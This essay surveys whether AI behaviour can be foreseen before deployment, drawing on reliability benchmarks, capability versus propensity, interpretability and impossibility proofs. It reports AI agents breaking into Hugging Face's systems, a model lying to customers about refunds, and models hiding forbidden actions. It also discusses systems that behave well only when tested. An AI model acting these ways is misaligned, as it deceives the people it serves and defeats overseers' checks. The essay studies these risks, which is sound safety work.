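# Can designers foresee what an AI system will do before it is deployed? Prediction and understanding as conditions of safety

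## What it means to foresee an AI system's behaviour

To foresee an AI system's behaviour is to state, before people rely on the system, what it will do when they use it, precisely enough that later events could prove the statement wrong. Engineers routinely do this for bridges and aircraft. It is much harder for current AI systems, and how far anyone can do it remains a research question. Some researchers hold that a system cannot count as safe unless its designers understand how it works, while others think that good enough prediction is sufficient.

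The difficulty starts with how AI systems are made. In conventional software, a programmer who automates refunds writes a rule that returns the money if the customer bought the item within the last thirty days. Anyone who reads the code can find that rule, and correct it if the program refunds a purchase on day forty. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains no such line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that it learns its task from data instead of following hand-written instructions. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research on the contrast with designed software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

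### From training to agents

A model is a very large mathematical function. With a language model, software first turns the text into numbers, and the model uses them to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece.

The weights are the numbers inside that function. They set how strongly each of its small computing units, loosely modelled on neurons, affects the units in the next layer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated office work. One of them, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of which are active at a time.

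Training sets the model's weights, which start out random, so its first guesses are useless. A training program shows the model a passage, compares its guess at the next fragment with the real one, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the result in a second stage, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. They choose the data, the rewards and the size of the network, but not the individual weights, and no weight has a label such as "thirty-day limit".

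A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, depend on the input. A message about a broken kettle produces different activations from one about a late parcel. A developer can record all of them. Working out what they mean is the task of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can be revealing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given a coding test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which VandeHei and Allen reproduce: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the model generates its chain of thought just as it generates its answer, so the text is not a direct record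 of the activations and may not match them.

An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as "look up this order". The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request, until the job is finished or something stops it. Because the software acts on what the model writes, a mistake in the text can lead to a mistaken payment. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had one of them run a real shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model's tools included web search and an email tool for ordering stock and asking people for physical help.

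### Four things one might predict

Suppose a kitchenware shop puts an agent on its website that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay refunds. The shop's rule allows refunds of up to $200 within thirty days of purchase, and staff handle all other refund requests. Asking what the agent will do involves at least four questions.

**A single output.** A customer writes on day 34 that her kettle came late and then broke. Even an exact copy of the conversation so far may not be enough to predict whether the agent will pay her, because the software draws each word fragment at random from the model's probabilities. *τ-bench* (2024), an early test of customer-service agents, kept the customer's instructions and the database the same across attempts. The outcome could still change because the agent and the model playing the customer both drew their words at random. A sensible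 forecast is therefore a probability that the agent will pay her.

Foreseeing an AI system's behaviour can mean predicting how often it will do something over many uses. A shop's accountant cares less about any single refund than about how many of next month's ten thousand conversations will end in a wrongful one. Estimating that number takes repeated trials. Li and colleagues ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated tasks, including changes and refunds to retail orders, and counted a run as a success only if it left the records correct and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of single attempts, but in all 20 attempts on only 47.5 per cent of the tasks.

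The gap between those two figures is smaller than it looks. If every attempt had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success, Opus 5 would have succeeded twenty times in a row on only about three tasks in ten thousand. So it must nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others, and a forecaster who knows the task can predict the result far better than one who knows only the average. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, is harder to predict, because it had at least one success and at least one failure on 78 per cent of the tasks.

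*τ-bench* introduced pass^k to measure this kind of dependability. It is the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trial runs, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With eighteen successes in twenty runs, the estimated chance of success is 90 per cent for one attempt and 55 per cent for all of five attempts.

An average also doesn't show where failures occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One fails mainly on winding roads, so its passengers know when not to use it. Another fails in no pattern that anyone can find. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the usual tests of agents, which report only a mean success rate.

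How often a system breaks rules needs to be measured separately from how often it succeeds. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-management software, includes 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, and the models obeyed them in between 84.8 and 95.2 per cent of checks. A business could tolerate some of those breaches, but not all of them.

**The worst case over all inputs.** The worst case covers every message that anyone could type, including one that a fraudster has spent a week refining, while a rate covers only the messages that customers happen to send. If a single message would make the agent send $10,000, or pay one customer's refund to another customer's card, the worst case includes that failure, however rarely ordinary customers would write the message. Once somebody posts it online, the rate changes too. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their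 overall reliability score because an average would hide them, as when an agent behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors find an upper limit on the damage by testing versions of a model without its safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. Sometimes a system outside the model can set the limit. If the shop's payment software rejects any refund above $200, nobody can obtain $10,000 in a single refund, whatever the model's weights contain, though someone might still obtain $200 fifty times.

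Even if the shop knew the agent's exact rate of wrongful refunds, it would not know what effects those refunds would have. Customers may learn that the word "broken" works and start using it, so that conversations no longer resemble the ones on which the shop measured the rate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists this kind of adaptation among the reasons why tests before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour after it. Chatbots also sometimes invent answers that sound like company policy, and according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay for the consequences. The same invented answer may do the shop no harm or lead to a lawsuit, depending on who reads it and what they do next. Predicting these effects requires knowledge of people and institutions that no test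 of the model provides.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All four questions depend on the distinction between capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries or when someone prompts it well. Propensity is what it tends to do, and how often, in a given range of situations. An agent that never pays improper refunds because it cannot work the payment tool may start paying them after the next upgrade. An agent that can pay them but doesn't has the same record, but its record is evidence about its propensity.

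TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a virtual vending-machine company for a year and out-earned every rival model, partly by avoiding refunds. Inc. reports that Andon Labs, the research group that built the test with Anthropic, listed "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's tactics. A shopkeeper who relied on a capability score would have seen this model ranked first and had no warning about the refunds.

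The two also have different mathematical shapes, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing. The chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task and *a* how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves:

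$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the task requires a value between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor *A* scales the peak to 1. For the refund agent, θ is generosity. The agent refuses valid claims if θ is below $b_l$ and pays fraudulent ones if it is above $b_u$. If no value of θ is too high, the upper limit is infinite and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

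Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. The strength of each tendency, estimated on one set of tasks, predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and tendency together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers measured tendencies with easy multiple-choice questions, so that failures would reflect tendency rather than lack of skill. The result therefore demonstrates the method well, but it is a weaker guide to how an agent will behave in the middle of a long dispute.

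*PropensityBench* (2025), which offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure to use them, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to behave safely. Developers therefore can't assume that propensities will improve as models become more capable, and have to measure propensity as well as capability.

### Predicting and understanding

Predicting a system means correctly stating what it will do. Understanding it means knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, well enough to say what it would do in cases nobody has observed. People often treat the two as the same. *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay in Scientific American, infers directly from the opacity of neural networks that they are unpredictable. That inference needs an argument, as two everyday cases show.

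Sailors and monks predicted tides long before anyone could explain them. A table of high water at London Bridge survives from the thirteenth century, about four hundred years before Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity. Their method needed only a record of past tides. At any one place, the time from the moon's highest point in the sky to the next high water is nearly the same at every new or full moon, and the moon reaches that point about fifty minutes later each day. At London Bridge the interval is 1 hour 58 minutes, so three days after a new moon high water comes at around 4.28.

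Weather, by contrast, is well understood but hard to predict far ahead. Physicists know the laws that govern air, heat and water vapour, and forecasters solve the equations that express them on some of the world's largest computers. But small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time, so a forecast for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead is of little use.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes using a second model that learns from past cases to predict when the first will succeed or behave safely, without explaining how the first works inside. This is much like a tide table based on past records. A captain who used London's tide times at Harwich, up the coast, would be almost two hours out, because records from one place can't be relied on in another unless somebody knows why they should apply there. Machine learning has the same problem, called distribution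 shift, when the situations in which a model is used differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Understanding is most valuable in situations that past records don't cover.

### Who needs the prediction, and what each can see

Developers, outside evaluators, regulators and buyers all have to predict how an AI system will behave, but they work from very different evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues sort them by their access to the model, from internal teams who can inspect everything about it to users who see only its output.

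| Who | What they need to know | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rates and worst cases across every permitted use | Weights, activations, training data and internal test results |
| Outside evaluator | Whether the developer's claims hold | Outputs and selected documents, sometimes internals, for a limited time |
| Regulator | Whether the system meets the law, and its effects on the public | Documents and logs, sometimes internals |
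| Buyer | Errors and costs in its own business | Outputs, plus its own customers and records |

No one in the table has complete information. The developer can read every activation but does not know the customers as the shop does, and the shop cannot inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the minimum access that outside evaluators can expect under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under that minimum, they may query the model with limited information and little time, and can offer only basic assurance.

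Whether more testing can make up for a lack of access to a model's internals depends on the question an evaluator is trying to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different levels of access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. More queries and computing power helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting that a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

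Outside investigators may not get full access to an AI system even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers were the only outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which they did over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

For anyone in the table, the work has a natural order. The shop must first decide what it needs to predict, such as the monthly rate of wrongful refunds and the largest sum one customer could extract. It must then find out which of these anyone can predict at all, and choose suitable methods, since twenty trial runs may be enough to estimate how often a common error occurs but will reveal little about a rare one. It can decide whether to release the agent, and with what limits on payments, only after that.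 Once the agent is released, the shop has to compare the refunds the agent pays with its own forecast.

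## Whether safety requires understanding how the system works

Suppose the kitchenware shop runs ten thousand test conversations and the agent never pays a wrongful refund. Nobody at the shop, or at the company that trained the model, can explain how the model determines who gets a refund. Researchers disagree about whether this record would justify calling the agent safe.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, outplayed the people who had written them. He thought such machines could be both effective and dangerous, because people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished.

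Set out in steps, the argument that safety requires understanding goes like this:

1. Designers can vouch for a system's safety in a new situation only if they have a justified prediction of what it will do there.
2. Observations of its past behaviour do not justify such a prediction by themselves.
3. Only knowledge of the mechanism that produces the behaviour can supply what is missing.
4. The designers of today's AI systems lack that knowledge.
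5. So they cannot vouch for the safety of those systems in new situations.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. It concerns what designers are entitled to claim, so the refund agent could still be perfectly safe, though nobody would be able to know it.

### How much has to be predicted

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves; if they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they had good reason to expect the moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), use the case to show that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it.

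They expect the same of any AI that works across many fields, and they admit that the resulting assurance sounds strange, like an engineer promising that his aeroplane is very safe when he has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Since nobody can check the system's behaviour in every context, they propose verifying what it is trying to do. That makes understanding more important, because somebody would have to find the system's aims by inspecting its design.

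Bostrom and Yudkowsky want more ordinary software to be both transparent and predictable. They imagine a bank whose program turns down black mortgage applicants although it never sees anyone's race. If the program is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts, but if it is a neural network, finding the cause may be nearly impossible. Predictability matters to the people affected by the program's decisions. Judges follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them, and a loan applicant has a similar interest in knowing what the program will do.

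A safety claim can also rest on predicting something other than the model, such as the payment software with its $200 limit. Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, base their "dependability perspective" on this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Their approach requires near-complete understanding of the components on which a system's safety depends. Engineers must know how each one works, what hazards it creates and how the design deals with them.

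Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They therefore try to design systems whose safety depends as little as possible on the neural network, using simpler components to monitor it and block dangerous actions. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call this the "safe use of AI" and contrast it with the pursuit of "safe AI", which they think rarely produces credible assurance.

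They acknowledge that a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, which usually takes more machine learning. They also note that for a general office agent, it is hard even to specify what a correct result would be. The shop would run into the same problem, because software can easily enforce a $200 limit but cannot easily check whether a customer's kettle arrived broken.

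The first premise is therefore acceptable if "what it will do" means the outcomes that matter and the prediction is allowed to cover the whole system, including its guards.

### What a good record leaves out

How far past behaviour can support a prediction depends on how rare the feared failure must be. Bloomfield and Rushby take airliners as their example, where a catastrophic failure may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose engineers test a system for *n* hours, see no failure and know nothing else about it. If they regarded every failure rate λ as equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *m* hours without failing is

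$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-\lambda n}\, e^{-\lambda m}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

On test evidence alone, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has a one in two chance of running another *n* hours without failure, and a one in eleven chance of running another 10*n*. Showing by tests alone that a system meets the airliner standard would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

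Regulators still certify airliners, because engineers know how the aircraft work. Suppose this knowledge makes them 95 per cent confident that a system contains no dangerous fault. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of another 10*n* failure-free hours is then at least 96 per cent, whatever failure rate a faulty system would have. The engineers' prior knowledge makes a test of the same length far more informative. Nobody can yet offer a comparable figure for a large neural network, so its developers can draw only much weaker conclusions from their tests.

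Many uses of AI can meet a much lower standard than airliners. By the same formula, ten thousand clean trial conversations give the shop about a 91 per cent chance that the next thousand will also be clean, and a shopkeeper might reasonably accept that. But the calculation assumes that the next thousand customers resemble the simulated ones.

It also assumes that the agent does not behave differently because it is being tested. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues that advanced AI could differ in this respect from almost every other technology, including bridges and rockets, which can be dangerous but do not try to appear safer than they are. A system whose objectives conflict with those of its developers may better achieve them by passing the developers' tests, and so may have an incentive to behave well while it is being watched.

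Something similar can happen without any intelligence. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying faster and faster. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the environment's inputs, they evolved to perform their tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. His test removed every organism that failed and left those that passed for whatever reason, so the organisms evolved to evade it without intending to deceive him.

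More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the organisms behaved differently where he measured them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the point about dishonest models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. The second premise is strong for very rare failures and for systems that can tell a test from real use, but weak for common errors in familiar conditions.

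### Things people trusted before they understood them

The third premise, that only knowledge of the mechanism can fill the gap, is the most disputed. Carlsmith comes close to it when he writes that ensuring safety requires "understanding a system well enough to predict its behavior". He argues that engineers made bridges and planes reliable partly by designing them piece by piece according to physical principles they knew, whereas developers of neural networks search for something that works and then experiment on it to find out what they have.

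But he adds that understanding comes in many varieties and degrees, and that it is an empirical question how much of the safety of past technologies came from understanding and how much from experiment. He expected case studies to be revealing. A few well-known cases count against the premise.

Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, seventy-two years before John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Regulators still approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials show that they work and are acceptably safe.

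Trials can do this because the patients in them have much the same bodies as the patients who will take the drug later, and because a pill acts the same way in a trial as it does outside one. When the patients differ, the record can mislead badly. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, although nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. It harmed more than ten thousand babies before it was withdrawn in 1961. AI developers can run far more trials than a drug company, and more cheaply, but they lack a stable population, since users change their habits and businesses keep giving agents new tools. They also cannot assume that a capable model behaves the same way in a trial as it does in use.

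Masons built cathedrals centuries before Galileo published an analysis of the strength of beams in 1638. They mostly copied proportions that had already stood for years and changed them a little at a time. This worked, though they did not know why, because the stones in such a building are seldom close to being crushed. Its stability therefore depends mainly on its shape, and a shape that stands in a small church will usually stand in a larger one. The method sometimes failed. At Beauvais in northern France, builders raised the choir vault to about 48 metres, higher than any other Gothic vault, and part of it fell in 1284, twelve years after they finished it.

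Bloomfield and Rushby read this history differently. They cite a Babylonian law, nearly four thousand years old, that punished a builder with death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, and they credit early builders with some grasp of stress and failure. This craft knowledge is a modest form of understanding, so the cathedrals are a weaker counterexample than the drugs.

AI developers also enlarge designs that have worked before, but they do it in months, and nobody knows of a reason why a larger model should keep the propensities of a smaller one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a safety assessment, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

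Training a neural network is more like selective breeding than like building. Farmers bred from their best animals for thousands of years before Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866. A calf is usually much like its parents, the farmer can watch it for years before breeding from it, and a fence limits the harm a bad-tempered bull can do. But in 1957, swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil. They interbred with local bees, and their fiercely defensive descendants reached Texas in 1990.

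The escape illustrates Carlsmith's distinction between accidents that stay contained and accidents that spread. The damage from a collapsed bridge doesn't spread, so engineers can learn from it and build the next one better. An engineered virus that leaves the laboratory spreads and gets harder to stop, which leaves much less room for trial and error. The refund agent is more like the bull because it can act only through the few tools the shop has connected, whereas an agent that could copy itself to other computers would be more like the bees.

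The most familiar objection is that people trust their colleagues without knowing anything about their neurons. In an essay for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that AI systems could earn trust in the same way. People ask one another for reasons, challenge the answers and notice when they contradict earlier ones. Users could keep questioning a model for as long as they use it, for instance by changing one assumption and checking whether its conclusion changes as it should. Chater and Myers suggest that practical trust may depend most on whether the system behaves coherently across contexts, responds to challenges and corrects itself.

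Chater and Myers accept the objection that a model's explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, but they point out that people are not much better. Psychologists have found that people often invent plausible reasons for their choices afterwards, without meaning to mislead anyone. If human explanations are still useful, their usefulness must come from cross-examination.

Chater and Myers say the comparison holds only up to a point. People share an evolutionary history and a kind of mind, so they can guess a good deal about a stranger before asking anything. Questioning is a good way to expose a muddled system, but a capable deceiver could pass every check for consistency. They think internal mechanisms still matter a great deal for the safety of powerful systems.

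Trust between people also depends on limits to what they can do. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money and has no particular loyalty to his client. The client pays Bob for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. But if Bob were a better hacker, he might be able to get into the account without the client knowing. An AI model also differs from a single contractor because a flaw in its weights is present in every copy.

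The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Trials, slow change, similarity and limited power have all justified trust in things that nobody understood. But each works only under certain conditions, and a very capable AI system might meet few of those conditions.

### How much designers know, and how soon

Few people dispute that designers do not fully understand their models. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, though the history of anaesthetics makes that doubtful. He argues more convincingly that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour whose causes they cannot see, and that banks cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the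 law requires them to explain.

Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped for the equivalent of a reliable brain scan for models within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the nearer goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that partial progress helps, since each advance in interpretability makes it possible to diagnose more problems.

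By late 2026, two interpretability teams had moved away from the most ambitious form of the project. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, from trying to fully explain the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Neither change shows that the 2027 goal is out of reach, because a tool might detect most problems without fully explaining the model.

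Wiener's main concern was that people must also understand a machine in time to act. He allowed that they might eventually understand any machine they could build, but this would help little if it took them years and the machine acted within seconds. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of a machine must develop in step with its performance. He also warned that if they cannot intervene once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they "really desire".

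Researchers often investigate why an AI system misbehaved after it has done so. Lindsey reports that his team now puts considerable effort into finding out what models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such work can improve later models, but it comes too late to protect people who have already been harmed.

Even full and timely understanding might not be enough. Carlsmith says that knowledge of the mechanism "isn't the fundamental issue", because an agent much more sophisticated than people could consider options that no human would think of. On a smaller scale, Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rules by which it chose its moves but could not predict what it would play.

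### Three versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one. The most demanding is that nobody can justifiably call an AI system safe without understanding how the model works. Aspirin and ether, which doctors used long before anyone could explain how they worked, count against the general principle behind this claim. So do systems in which a well-understood guard prevents the harm. These objections apply less to Bloomfield and Rushby, who require understanding only of the components on which safety depends. They also have in mind much stricter standards than those used in medicine. Doctors prescribe useful drugs that seriously harm one patient in ten thousand, but regulators would ground an airliner that failed that often.

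A more modest claim is that understanding is one source of evidence among several. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Anthropic's risk assessment also combines several arguments, including its experience with earlier models, an examination of the training process and an alignment assessment. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, written partly in reply to Amodei's 2025 essay, disputes that studying a model's internals is a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. That objection counts against relying on interpretability alone, but interpretability could still serve as one kind of evidence.

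Drugs, cathedrals and trustworthy colleagues are not counterexamples to the modest claim. Its weakness is that several pieces of evidence may fail together. If a model recognises tests, its good results on earlier and new tests and its coherent answers to questions may all mislead for the same reason. Evidence from inside the model is valuable here because it might not fail along with the rest.

Understanding may become necessary only once a system is capable enough. Amodei leans toward this view in his 2025 essay. He discusses opaque models already in use as a problem to reduce, but finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how systems with far greater autonomy work. The argument for a threshold is that the substitutes for understanding get weaker as models improve. A model that is better at hacking can get past the limits on its access, and one that is better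 at lying can survive cross-examination. Reading a model's chain of thought is already becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The historical counterexamples do little to weaken this version, since no drug or vault could respond to being tested. Carlsmith's doubt is a more serious objection. If people cannot predict a system far more capable than themselves even when they know how it works, learning how it works will not make it safe to release. Its developers would then have to confine it or not build it.

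No one has said exactly where the threshold lies. It probably isn't a single level of intelligence, because the substitutes for understanding fail for different reasons. A brilliant model that can only suggest chess moves may need less scrutiny than a mediocre one that controls a power station. A better guide is whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it could get around the guards, and whether people could undo its mistakes. The shop can reverse a wrongful refund or, at worst, absorb a $200 loss, so it can reasonably start with a tested error rate and a payment limit before anyone can explain the weights.

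## Which predictions are impossible and which remain possible

Carlsmith doubted that people could foresee what a far more capable system would do, even if they knew how it worked. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), goes further and offers a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to say "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know the objectives. The proof works by contradiction:

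1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any human.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself, by doing whatever she predicts the system would do.
3. That would make her as smart as the system.
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends on the word "every". A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, but still lose the game. The proof therefore rules out only a complete and accurate forecast of the system's decisions.

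It also assumes that the person works unaided. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, gives much the same argument in *Vinge's Principle*, but says explicitly that people cannot predict a superhuman chess program's exact moves "without machine aid". A reader replied that somebody could work through the program's calculations on paper. That would take impossibly long by hand, but a second computer can do it easily. A developer who runs a copy of the refund agent on a customer's message, with the same random draws, can see the answer before the customer does. She doesn't have to be as clever as the agent, but she needs the exact message, which nobody has before release.

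Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns a system's actions, while safety depends on the outcomes of those actions.

### Predicting who will win

The Deep Blue case has already shown that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting who will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives another example, a match between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays chess so poorly that he would guess the same next move for either man, but he can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will win.

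Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* extends this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves at every turn, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast for any single move is then the same for both programs, but she expects a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the moves she considered, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

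The probabilities of Deep Blue's individual moves don't reflect that it chooses them to win. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions but surer of their result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character much smarter than himself.

An observer can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, but only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive if his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the same skill would make a missed flight more likely, and the first few turns might look the same.

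In chess, everyone knows from the rules what the players are trying to do, but nobody has a comparable guarantee about a trained model's goals. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing mysterious in predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that produce it, because anyone can predict a room's temperature from its thermostat setting without knowing when the heating will come on. He added that when a black box produces consistent results through varying actions, we can infer that it contains a control system. A good track record can therefore substitute for direct knowledge of a system's goal, at least in familiar situations.

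An agent is also easier to predict when its options are limited. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no agent can surprise them by playing better. As Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't knock over the board.

### Explanations that nobody could follow

Designers who don't know a system's goal might ask it to explain its decisions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that this must sometimes fail. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of some decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

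His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

He supports this with a counting argument. There are $2^N$ strings of *N* binary digits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened description of a decision, some decisions must therefore have no explanation.

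The argument shows that incompressible decisions can exist, but not that they are common or that the dangerous ones are among them. A forecaster also doesn't need complete accuracy. If the two main facts settle 97 per cent of mortgage decisions, an auditor can predict most of them and measure her error rate. Some brilliant decisions also have manageable explanations. Yampolskiy mentions a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves.

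### Arbitrary programs and fixed networks

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general limit. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever pays a wrongful refund. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

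To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever pay a wrongful refund. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A in isolation, then pays a wrongful refund if A finishes. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether A ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A, so the checker cannot exist. The theorem covers arbitrary programs because A can be any program.

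*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that can carry out any computation, and concludes that no verifier can certify that they will behave safely on all inputs. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why such results matter less in practice than they seem to. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, but engineers still make reliable calculators by designing a particular program that they can check.

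A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output is also a particular program. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads, and receives prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts is

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

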